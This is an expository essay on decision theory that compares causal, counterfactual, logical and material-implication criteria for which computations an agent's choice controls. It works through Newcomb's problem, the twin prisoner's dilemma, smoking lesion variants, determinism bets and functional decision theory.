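# Which computations an agent's decision controls: causal, counterfactual, logical and material-implication criteria

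## What does it mean to say that a choice controls a computation?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts. Most decision theorists accept the same recipe in outline. The agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a utility (a number for how much she wants it), multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome if she does the act, and adds up the products. The sum is the act's expected utility, and she should do the act with the highest:

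EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The difficulty is how to interpret the word "if". Kment summarizes the two established answers in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Evidential decision theorists hold that an option's value depends on its evidential connections with the possible outcomes, while causal decision theorists hold that it depends on the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections with them.

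For most choices the two answers agree, because an act is usually evidence only for what it causes. They differ when some other process runs the agent's own reasoning or predicts it. A copy of the agent in another room will do what she does, although she cannot causally affect it. Adherents of several newer theories (timeless, functional and updateless decision theory) hold that she should count the copy's move among the consequences of her own, and that she should do the same with a good enough prediction. They therefore need a rule for which computations count. Here, *control* is the relation that a choice must have to a computation's output for the agent to count that output among the consequences of the choice, and a *criterion of control* is a rule for when that relation holds.

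### Three decision problems

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect. The agent's own payoffs are as follows, with dollars standing for utility:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
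|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, defecting brings the agent $1,000 more, either $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 or $1,000 instead of nothing. But if the twin is an exact copy in exactly the same situation, the two cells in which their moves differ will never occur. That leaves the diagonal, where cooperating brings her $1,000,000 and defecting brings her $1,000. Which comparison she should make depends on whether she should hold the twin's move fixed while she considers her own, which the table does not specify.

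Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor in the twin's place. A transparent box A contains $1,000. An opaque box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone, and she has since left. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). If she conditions on each act in turn, her expectations are:

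One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor need not be nearly this accurate. If she predicts one-boxers and two-boxers equally well, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Causal decision theorists still take both boxes, because the act cannot affect what is already in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares credit David Lewis with showing in 1979 that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same decision-theoretic structure.

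The smoking lesion problem suggests the opposite conclusion. In this problem, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it, while 1% of everyone else gets the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. To match Newcomb's problem as closely as possible, suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does. The agent's expected value is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on refraining, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 conditional on smoking. These figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but giving up cigarettes to avoid a lesion that one already has or lacks looks like a plain mistake. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a version in which abstaining is a worse mistake, because the act protects against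 the disease. Among people with a certain gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 99% of those who do not. Chewers still die of abscesses far more often overall, because the gene also makes people chew gum.

Conditional expectations alone, then, do not distinguish the predictor from the lesion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that there is no difference to find, and that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a causal decision theorist who is offered two binding commitments in advance, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She would gladly accept the first, provided it took effect before the prediction, and reject the second. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems differ in some way that matters to the decision. The inference is weaker than it looks, because an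 early commitment is itself a physical cause of the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can explain the asymmetry without conceding anything about the later choice. The asymmetry still suggests that the difference may lie in access to the agent's reasoning, which the predictor examines and the lesion does not.

### Choices as outputs

To ask precisely about control, we have to describe the agent and her surroundings in the same terms. A *computation* is a fixed procedure applied to a fixed input, so its output is the same wherever and whenever anyone runs it. A *deterministic* agent always does the same act given the same beliefs, goals and observations. Her deliberation computes a mathematical function from those things to an act, called her *decision function*. Wei Dai used this picture in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced updateless decision theory. There,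 the agent is a piece of source code S, a string X holds all its memories and sensory data, and its decision is the output string Y. So on any one occasion, the agent's choice is the output of a single computation.

Decision theorists can treat the world around the agent as a computation as well. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, takes up a model of Newcomb's problem by Vladimir Slepnev in the form of a *world program*, which has no inputs, computes everything that happens (the agent's choice included) and returns a utility. Write A() for the agent's output, with 1 for taking box B alone and 2 for taking both. Assume for simplicity that the predictor never errs. The program is then:

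box B = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and 0 if A() = 2

payoff = box B, plus 1,000 if A() = 2

A() occurs twice, once for the prediction and once for the act. A takes no outside inputs either, so a programmer could replace both calls with its code and get one long program with no setting for the agent or anyone else to adjust.

Nesov then alters the example so that the prediction comes from a second program, A2(), which is known to produce the same output as A but need not have similar code. Someone who searched the world program for the agent's code would find it only at the act, and might conclude that the agent controls the act but not the prediction. Nesov concludes that the problem statement should not specify how the world depends on the agent, and that the agent must work this out from the definitions of the two programs. This leaves open what counts as working it out correctly, which a criterion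 of control has to specify.

### Changing an output and determining it

A program without inputs has only one output. If A() = 1, this was true before anyone ran A, just as 6288 + 1048 equaled 7336 before anyone built a calculator. Controlling the output therefore cannot mean changing it from one value to another, because it never had another value. This applies to the agent's own act as much as to the copy's. Yudkowsky points out that once we specify an agent's beliefs and decision algorithm exactly, all but one of the decisions she imagines are logically impossible. She can consider them all only because she does not yet know which one is possible.

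Her deliberation still determines the output in a sense. The output is 1 because her weighing of the options favours 1, and in general one finds out the output by carrying out that weighing or something equivalent. Nesov explains that the agent usually cannot prove beforehand that A() = 1, but she can settle whether it is true and then infer other things from it, possibly including facts about the world program's output. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Timeless Control* answers a related worry, that if the past fixes the future, the present plays no part in determining it. He replies that nobody can compute the future from the past without also computing something that looks exactly like the present.

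A short argument leads from here to the claim that control extends beyond causation. Suppose a deterministic agent runs as software, and an exact copy of it runs light-years away with identical inputs. Each has a whiteboard. The copy writes whatever the agent writes, and no signal could travel between them in time to explain the match. If the agent wants a particular word on the distant board, it can guarantee that by writing the word on its own board.

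The copy can also be in the past. Someone stores a copy of the agent on Monday, the agent chooses on Friday, and on Saturday a technician runs the copy with Friday's inputs and it makes the same choice. What the Monday state would do with those inputs was already fixed on Monday, yet the agent seems free to settle it on Friday. A defender of this kind of control will grant that nothing about Monday changed during the week, but will reply that in a deterministic world nothing about the future changes either, since it too is only ever one way. If people control their futures in such a world, then something can be fixed and still be under someone's control, so the fact that the copy's output was fixed is no reason to deny that the agent controls it. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives a similar case from Gary Drescher,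 in which a person, by raising a hand today, settles whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead, under physical law, to that action.

This answers the objection from fixity but does not supply a criterion. A causal decision theorist can accept that people control some things that are already fixed, and add that causation determines which ones. She can also point to two atoms that start with the same position and velocity in identical surroundings. They move alike ever after, but no one supposes that either controls the other, so matching behaviour cannot be enough. The natural reply is that atoms do not deliberate, whereas a single process of weighing reasons is behind what appears on both whiteboards. That seems right, but it gives no guidance when the second computation is less than a full copy. Drescher's case also raises a problem. If raising a hand is enough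 to settle a fact about the remote past, agents can very easily control facts of that sort, and a criterion has to pick out the ones that should affect what the agent does.

### Three readings of "if"

The candidate criteria rest on different conditionals, and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates two of the readings with a well-known pair of sentences:

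- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Someone did kill Kennedy, so the first sentence is true. If Oswald acted alone and no one else stood ready, the second is false.

Arbital pairs the first sentence with a *conditional probability*. If K is "someone else killed Kennedy" and O is "Oswald killed Kennedy", this is P(K | not-O), which equals P(K and not-O) divided by P(not-O). To compute it, one starts from everything one believes, including that Kennedy died, discards the possibilities in which Oswald killed him, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The second sentence is a *counterfactual*. To evaluate it, one keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, replaces that decision, and works out what would have followed. Most philosophers favour an account on which a counterfactual is true when its "then" clause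 holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" clause holds. David Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world.

The third reading is the *material conditional*, on which "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q". A material conditional is therefore true whenever its "if" clause is false. Given that Oswald did kill Kennedy, "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, nobody did" are both true on this reading.

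Yudkowsky and Soares use a more everyday example to show why an agent should care about the difference between the first two. A rational agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

We can apply the three readings to Newcomb's problem, for an agent who in fact outputs 1 and finds the million. On the material reading, "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,000" and "if A() = 2, the payoff is $1,001,000" are both true. The conditional probability of a full box given A() = 2 is 0.01 for an observer who trusts the predictor's record and is unsure of the agent's choice, but it is undefined for an observer certain that A() = 1, because the formula divides by zero.

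The counterfactual is harder to evaluate because it depends on what one holds fixed. If the agent had taken both boxes, box B might still have been full, or the predictor might have foreseen the choice and left it empty. Nelson Goodman described the general problem in 1947. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, but must not also assume that the match stayed unlit, even though that is equally true. One would like to keep only the facts that would still have been true if the match had been struck, but that rule explains one counterfactual by means of others.

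A further complication is that "A() = 2" is mathematically impossible here, because it misstates the output of a computation. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a *counterpossible*. On Lewis's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a counterfactual is true whenever no accessible world satisfies its "if" clause. Without amendment, this account makes every counterfactual about an output that A does not give true, so it fails to discriminate between them, just as the material conditional does.

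### Four criteria and five test computations

Four candidate criteria are in play. Let C be any computation other than the agent's own.

- On the causal criterion, the choice controls C if C's output depends, through physical cause and effect, on the agent's act.
- On the counterfactual criterion, the choice controls C if C would have had a different output had the agent's decision function had a different output.
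- On the material-implication criterion, the choice controls C if the agent can prove "if A() = 1 then C() = c" and "if A() = 2 then C() = d", where c and d differ and "if" has its material sense.
- On the criterion of logical correlation, the choice controls C if learning A's output would alter the probabilities that a reasoner gives to C's output, when she has not yet computed either.

Causal decision theorists often state their view with counterfactuals too. The second criterion differs from theirs in its "if" clause, which is about the output of a function rather than a physical act.

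Experiments are of limited help in choosing among the four criteria because, as Yudkowsky observes, the dispute is about the consequences of acts the agent does not perform, which she never sees. Writers therefore argue largely from cases. Five cases are enough for all four criteria. In each, A is a deterministic agent that outputs 1 or 2, and the question is whether A's choice controls the other computation.

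The first is an exact copy, which runs A's code on A's input. This is the twin in the prisoner's dilemma, where 1 means cooperating and 2 means defecting.

The reversed copy runs the same code as A on the same input and then swaps the result, so it outputs 2 if A outputs 1 and 1 if A outputs 2. Its output never matches A's, but anyone who knows one output can work out the other.

A predictor has A's code and input as data, and may work out A's output by proving a theorem about it or finding a shortcut, without running the code step by step. Nesov's A2() can be a program of this kind, with the same output as A but perhaps none of the same code.

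A forecaster who has never seen A's code has records of agents that resemble A in their origin and past behaviour. He finds that 99% of them chose 1, so he forecasts that A will choose 1. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between smoking and cancer in the lesion case "merely statistical", and the forecaster's evidence is also only statistical. His forecasts may still be as accurate as the predictor's.

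The last example is a pocket calculator that adds 6288 and 1048 and displays 7336. Arithmetic fixes its output, just as A's code and input fix A's output. Hardly anyone would say that an agent deciding between one box and two controls that sum, and a criterion of control should explain why.

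## Does a choice control only what the act causes?

Causal decision theorists hold that a choice controls only what the act causes, so another computation's output counts only if it depends physically on the act. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) uses a watch to show how this differs from the evidential view. Suppose you don't know how wealthy you are. Learning that you own a Rolex and not a Timex is good evidence that you are rich. But buying a Rolex instead of a Timex makes you poorer, because it costs much more. An evidential decision theorist evaluates an act as if she were learning that she had done it, while a causal decision theorist evaluates it by what it would bring about.

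### Three versions of the formula

Gibbard and Harper's version, the simplest, uses counterfactuals. As Kment presents it, the agent weights each outcome by the probability of a conditional:

EU(a) = Σ P(if she were to do a, o would result) × U(o)

The evidential formula has the conditional probability P(o | a) in the same place. To apply the causal formula, we need to know what would have happened if she had acted differently. Kment uses Lewis's 1979 account, on which the closest worlds where she acts differently match the actual world until the time of the act, or shortly before it, and then diverge just enough for her to do a. Nearly all of the past, including yesterday's prediction, is therefore independent of the act. The causal formula is limited because it requires the agent to be certain that each act has one outcome that would result from it. If she thinks the outcome depends partly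 on chance, there may be several outcomes that might result from an act but no single outcome that would.

Lewis's own version, from 1981, does not need this assumption. A *dependency hypothesis* is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. She is usually unsure which such hypothesis K is true, so she averages over them:

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a and K)

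The probability here has to be P(K), not P(K | a), which would make the formula give the act's evidential value instead. Lewis calls this point essential in a passage quoted by Neal (2026) in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*.

A third version uses interventions. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formulates it with *structural equations*, which compute each variable in a model from its direct causes. To work out what would happen if the agent did a, one deletes the equation for her act, sets the act to a in all the other equations, and recomputes. This intervention is written do(a), and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given do(a). Whatever normally produces the act, such as a lesion or the brain state that a predictor scanned, keeps its value, because the model does not compute it from the act.

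The three versions agree on what matters for control. If the agent is certain that something is causally independent of her act, supposing that she does the act doesn't change its probability.

### Why the causal theorist defects against her twin

Let p be the agent's probability that her twin cooperates. Since her act has no causal effect on the twin, she uses the same p for both acts:

EU(cooperate) = p × $1,000,000

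EU(defect) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating whatever p is. Knowing that the twin is an exact copy may change p, but not this difference. For example, an agent who notices that she is about to defect should lower p almost to zero.

The best defence of this reasoning appeals to what a better-informed person would advise. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a friend who helped to fill the boxes in Newcomb's problem and knows what is in box B. Whether it is empty or full, she will want you to take both boxes. You therefore know which act is best in light of all the facts, and it seems perverse to do the other one. An evidential decision theorist should pay £100,000 to stop the predictor revealing the contents, since she would take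 both boxes once she knew them.

One-boxers respond that they end up rich and two-boxers do not. Causal theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The predictor in effect offered one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and two-boxers a choice between nothing and $1,000. One-boxers are richer because they had better options, even though they chose the worse of the two. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class.

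This answer is persuasive when something other than the agent's reasoning determined which options she got. Neal describes a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers who come from the same population but are not copies. If many such people are paired at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. Cooperators can do better on average if there are several populations with different rates of cooperation and each person meets someone from her own, but nobody chooses which population she comes from. With an exact copy, the population consists of the agent and her twin, and its behavior is just the output of her current deliberation, so it is much less clear that she can regard that behavior as a matter of luck.

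The friend's advice is also less decisive than it looks. Neal reports Ahmed's objection that an agent who learns what is in the box then faces a different problem, because her act is no longer evidence about the contents. In terms of computations, an agent who is told what her copy did has an input that the copy lacked, so her choice given that information is the output of a different computation.

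### Verdicts on the five computations

By the causal criterion, A's choice controls none of the five test computations, because no signal passes from A's act to the copy, the reversed copy, the predictor, the forecaster or the calculator. A copy that runs on Saturday, after A acts on Friday, is as far outside A's control as one that ran on Thursday, provided nobody tells it what A did. A's choice would control one of these computations only if someone added a physical connection, for example by watching A and typing its move into the calculator.

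This makes the criterion easy to apply, and it gives the answer almost everyone wants for the calculator. But it also treats the exact copy the same way as the calculator, which its critics find hard to accept.

Neal makes a good case that the verdict on the forecaster is right. In his *impersonal Newcomb problem*, the predictor makes one prediction for a whole population, say all adults in Toronto. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box, and that everyone's box B contains the million if the figure is 80%. Someone who considers herself typical, and who starts out thinking the two figures equally likely, should be 80% confident of a full box if she finds herself taking one box:

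(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking one box. Yet all participants find the same thing in box B, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take only box B. Neal argues that the same reasoning applies to predictors who sort people into categories and predict each person's choice from what their category usually does.

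### A lesion that affects the decision rule

In the usual smoking lesion problem, evidential decision theorists can justify smoking with the *tickle defence*. Someone who notices that she wants to smoke already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

Neal changes the story so that this defence fails. Everybody wants to smoke, and everybody knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. The lesion affects how people decide. People with the lesion tend to reason as causal decision theorists and smoke, while people without it tend to abstain. Since everybody wants to smoke, noticing that desire beforehand does not tell people whether they have the lesion, so the decision to smoke is itself evidence of cancer.

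Ahmed dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd, because it would also have to promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Ellery Eells argued that rational people would all use the same rule, with or without the lesion. Neal answers the first objection by stipulating that everyone knows the facts, and the second by pointing to the debate on Newcomb's problem, which shows that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades. He thinks the agent should still smoke. He considers it plainly irrational that an evidential decision theorist would pay a small sum to learn whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer was.

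If Neal is right, an evidential connection that runs through the agent's reasoning is not enough for control. In his case the lesion influences how the agent reasons, so we can't distinguish it from the predictor by saying that it has no connection with her reasoning, which had looked like a promising way to do so. The two cases still differ in direction, because the predictor works out the conclusion of her reasoning and fills the box to match, while nobody gives her a lesion to match her conclusion. Neal's case is therefore a stronger objection to evidential decision theory than to the claim that the agent controls the prediction.

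### An agent that may be the simulation

Neal thinks that causal decision theorists should take one box when the predictions are almost perfectly accurate. He argues that nobody could predict people this well without simulating their thoughts in detail. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how one's internal states work, not on what one is made of. The simulated participant is then conscious and cannot tell that she is simulated. So a deliberating agent does not know whether she is standing in front of the boxes or running on the predictor's computer. If she is running on the computer, her act is an ordinary physical cause of what goes into box B.

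Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to get the money in either case. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, it gains the real person $1,000,000, whatever the real person goes on to do. The causal advantage of taking one box is therefore:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

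The evidential advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, or about twice as much when accuracy is nearly perfect. The evidential calculation also counts the matching choice that the other participant probably makes, whereas the causal calculation counts only the effects of the agent's own act.

The agent still controls only what her act causes, but she is unsure whether she is the real person or the simulation. The argument also works only if she would care about the real person even if she were the simulation. Otherwise only the case in which she is real matters to her, and she should take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, but in the twin dilemma an agent normally does care only about her own payoff, and defecting brings her $1,000 more whichever twin she is. Finally, the predictor has to run something that the agent might be. The predictor among the test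 computations may prove a theorem about A's output without running A, and then there is no simulated agent. Neal considers only prediction by statistics or simulation, which leaves this case out. He accepts that a predictor could copy a digital participant exactly, but he sets that aside as a different problem.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which beats always taking one box by eight cents on average. He concludes that the real and simulated participants are not one person making one choice. But the gain requires each of them to draw a separate random number, which a deterministic agent and its exact copy cannot do.

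### Choosing an act and choosing a theory

Sjölander asks which decision theory a policymaker should have everyone in a population follow if she wants to maximize average utility. In his framework, causal agents choose the act that would give the highest average utility if everyone in the population did it. He proposes *personal decision theory*, on which each agent instead maximizes her own utility under the intervention. Suppose that smoking is better for 60% of people and worse for the other 40%, with a utility of 1 for the better act and 0 for the worse. Well-informed causal agents would all smoke, for an average utility of 0.6, while well-informed personal agents would each choose the act that is better for them, for an average of 1.

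He proves that no decision theory has a higher average than personal decision theory, given two assumptions:

- The agents' beliefs about the quantities they maximize are correct. For a personal agent, this means knowing exactly what her own utility would be under each act.
- The theory that an agent follows affects her utility only through her act.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption, because if every agent knows which act is best for her and does it, no other choice of acts could do better. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood causal decision theory in this personal way.

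Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory the agent follows and fill box B accordingly. Causal and personal agents both take two boxes, while evidential agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which making people causal instead of evidential agents raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Causal agents then do better on average only if

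Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

This distinguishes the forecaster from the predictor. If changing A's decision theory would not change the forecaster's records, Δ is zero and two-boxers do better by $1,000. If the predictor reads A's code, Δ may be close to 1, in which case two-boxers do worse by about $999,000.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, just as she can accept that committing early to taking one box is valuable. Δ measures the effect of having a certain theory, but an agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act. Functional decision theorists disagree with her here because they intervene on the decision function instead of the act.

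### When the past and the laws fix the act

So far we have assumed that the causal theorist can at least say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Determinism makes this difficult. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents the difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
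2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If two things would have been true, and together they necessitate a third, the third would have been true as well.

If the laws are deterministic, they and the initial conditions together necessitate every truth. Claims 1, 2 and 4 therefore imply that everything actually true would still have been true if you had chosen differently, which contradicts claim 3. Lewis gave up claim 1 and held that a small "miracle", a violation of the actual laws, would have occurred just before the act. Others, including Cian Dorr, give up claim 2 and hold that the past would have been different all the way back.

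Ahmed turned this into bets that causal decision theorists seem bound to lose. In the first, the agent can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, necessitates that she keeps it down. Kment gives these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

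The agent is certain of determinism. P is about yesterday, so on Lewis's account its truth does not depend on what she does. If q is her probability for P, the causal expectations are:

EU(raise) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

EU(keep down) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Raising the arm pays $9 more than keeping it down, whether P is true or false. But P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she knows she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she doesn't. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that she should keep it down. As in the twin dilemma, one act is better in each column, but two of the four cells can never occur. Anyone who agrees with them about the arm therefore needs a further reason to defect against an exact copy.

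The second bet concerns the laws. The agent must assert or deny L, a deterministic theory she is confident is true, and she wants only to speak the truth. Suppose that L would be true if she asserted it. On Lewis's account, the past would have been the same if she had denied L. But L and that past together lead to her asserting L, so if she had denied L, it would have been false and her denial true. Since a denial would be true whenever an assertion would be, denying L has at least as high a causal expected utility as asserting it, however confident she is in L.

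Giving up claim 2 instead of claim 1 solves the problem with both bets, but it creates problems with others. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is certain that the universe began in conditions c. Bet a pays $10 if it did and nothing if it did not. Bet b pays $1 if it did and $11 if it did not. She should obviously take a. But if she takes a, she must think that the universe would have begun differently had she taken b, and that b would then have paid $11. If she takes b and gets $1, she must think that a would have paid nothing. So b has the higher causal expected utility whichever bet she takes.

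Adam Elga's argument, which Fusco restates, does not depend on a particular account of counterfactuals. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent is confident in, and let H be the proposition that the initial conditions were ones that, under D, lead to her raising her hand. She faces two problems. In the first, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false. A causal decision theorist will want to raise her hand, because she believes D. In the second, she gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she does not raise her hand. Here a causal decision theorist will want to keep her hand down, because this is Newcomb's problem with the remote past in place of the predictor.

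Write P₁ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P₂ for those on the supposition that she does not. The proof then comes down to four steps:

- To prefer raising her hand in the first problem, she needs P₁(D) > P₂(not-D).
- To prefer not raising it in the second, however small the sure payment, she needs P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H).
- If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D).
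- If she does not raise it and H is true, D must be false. So P₂(not-D) ≥ P₂(H).

Together these give P₂(not-D) ≥ P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D) > P₂(not-D), which is a contradiction. So no way of supposing an act, causal or otherwise, can obey these constraints and yield both preferences.

### Replies on behalf of causal decision theory

Fusco challenges the proof's assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. Fusco treats the laws as a predictor that the agent trusts whatever she does. As the agent comes to expect that she will raise her hand, she should become more confident that the past was of the kind that leads to it. In Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory, the agent takes account of such changes while she deliberates. Her probabilities for H may therefore differ between the two problems by the time she acts, and the inequalities no longer form a chain.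 This reply does not change the causal criterion, because leaning towards an act gives the agent evidence about the past but no influence over it.

Gallow keeps the first three claims and rejects the fourth. On his view, both the laws and the past would have been the same if you had chosen differently, even though together they necessitate your actual choice. This fits the causal criterion very closely, since a choice then controls neither the laws nor the past. A drawback is that no possible world contains everything that would have been the case. The view gives the right answer in Gallow's own bets. It seems to help less with the bet about the arm, where the trouble comes from treating a proposition about yesterday as independent of the act, because Gallow also treats it as independent.

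Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson change the decision theory instead of the semantics. In their "selective" causal decision theory, the agent still deliberates with counterfactuals but leaves out those that are irrelevant to deliberation, which they think include the troublesome ones in deterministic cases. James Joyce, by contrast, denies that the bets are genuine decisions. That reply would cause problems here, because every test case has a deterministic agent who deliberates without yet knowing what it will do.

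Kment makes the largest concession. He holds that the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision does not causally affect. In the arm bet, this means assuming that the past allows her to raise her arm when she considers raising it, and so that P is false. When she considers keeping it down, she assumes that P is true. The comparison is then between −$1 and $1. More generally, an act's value is a weighted average:

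value of a = w × (evidential value of a, if unaffected facts determine her act) + (1 − w) × (causal value of a, if they do not)

The weight w depends on how confident the agent is that facts outside her causal influence determine what she does. An agent who is certain of this has w = 1 and should follow evidential decision theory. So if A knows that it is deterministic, it should cooperate with its copy and take one box. But it should also take one box when facing the forecaster, and give up cigarettes because of Neal's lesion, since its act is also evidence about the forecaster's prediction and the lesion. Kment's theory starts from a causal distinction between the facts that a decision affects and those it does not, but for a deterministic agent that distinction no longer limits which computations count.

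## Does a choice control whatever would change if the decision function had a different output?

Kment's revision allows a deterministic agent to cooperate with its copy, but it also counts the forecaster and the lesion as controlled by the agent's decision. Functional decision theorists want to count the copy and the predictor, but not the forecaster or the lesion. They therefore use the counterfactual criterion, which traces what would follow from a different output of the agent's decision function instead of a different physical act.

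### Origins

The underlying idea predates the theory. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe who throws a stone if he does. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the second throw. His throw doesn't truly cause his double's, but he can get a bird killed in the other half by throwing a stone in his own.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) defended cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on similar grounds. If defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also right for the other, because both face the same choice. A player cannot cause the other's cooperation, but her own cooperation can entail it, so she can cooperate as a means to that end. Drescher called this "subjunctive reciprocity".

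Yudkowsky turned the idea into a procedure in his timeless decision theory of 2010. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarizes the rule: an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, wherever anything runs or simulates it. She starts with a causal graph of the world and adds nodes for the outputs of computations she can describe but has not finished. She then conditions on what she knows about the starting point of her own decision computation, so that whatever influenced the computation, such as a gene, is no further evidence about its output. Finally, she compares her options by intervening on the node for that output. Yudkowsky concludes that she will take one box and cooperate with her twin, but will side with causal theorists on problems like the smoking lesion. Functional decision theory later succeeded this theory.

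### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. Their designs may differ, but if they work properly, they will both display 7336. Someone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, although a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both machines *subjunctively depends* on the function they compute. They think an agent and an accurate predictor are related in the same way.

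Two calculators can agree without a common cause. Any two on Earth share some history, but humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators at opposite ends of the universe that give the same answers. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the relation need not be causal, though they treat causal dependence as a special case of it. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her writing depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the display had been different.

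A choice does not control something merely because the two are correlated. Suppose the Paris calculator is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The smoking lesion is a harder case because the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, whereas nothing connects the colours of the two calculators. To exclude the lesion from what the choice controls, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the point that only the predictor evaluates the agent's decision.

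### Intervening on the output

The formal rule takes over the intervention from causal models. The agent needs a probability distribution and a graph with nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events. One node might represent 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Let F be the node for the output of her own decision function, given her present beliefs, goals and observations. For each act a, she sets F to a, recomputes everything downstream of F, and leaves the rest alone:

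EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o)

The causal rule has do(act = a) in the same place. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the difference as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." F refers to a model that contains F, but this is harmless because the agent can have a variable for an output without knowing its value, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene shows how to construct a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

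In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision function's output, F, determines the act and influences the prediction, the prediction influences whether box B is full, and the payoff depends on the act and the box. Box B is full with probability 0.99 if we set F to "one box" and 0.01 if we set it to "two boxes". The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same values an evidential theorist gets by conditioning on each act.

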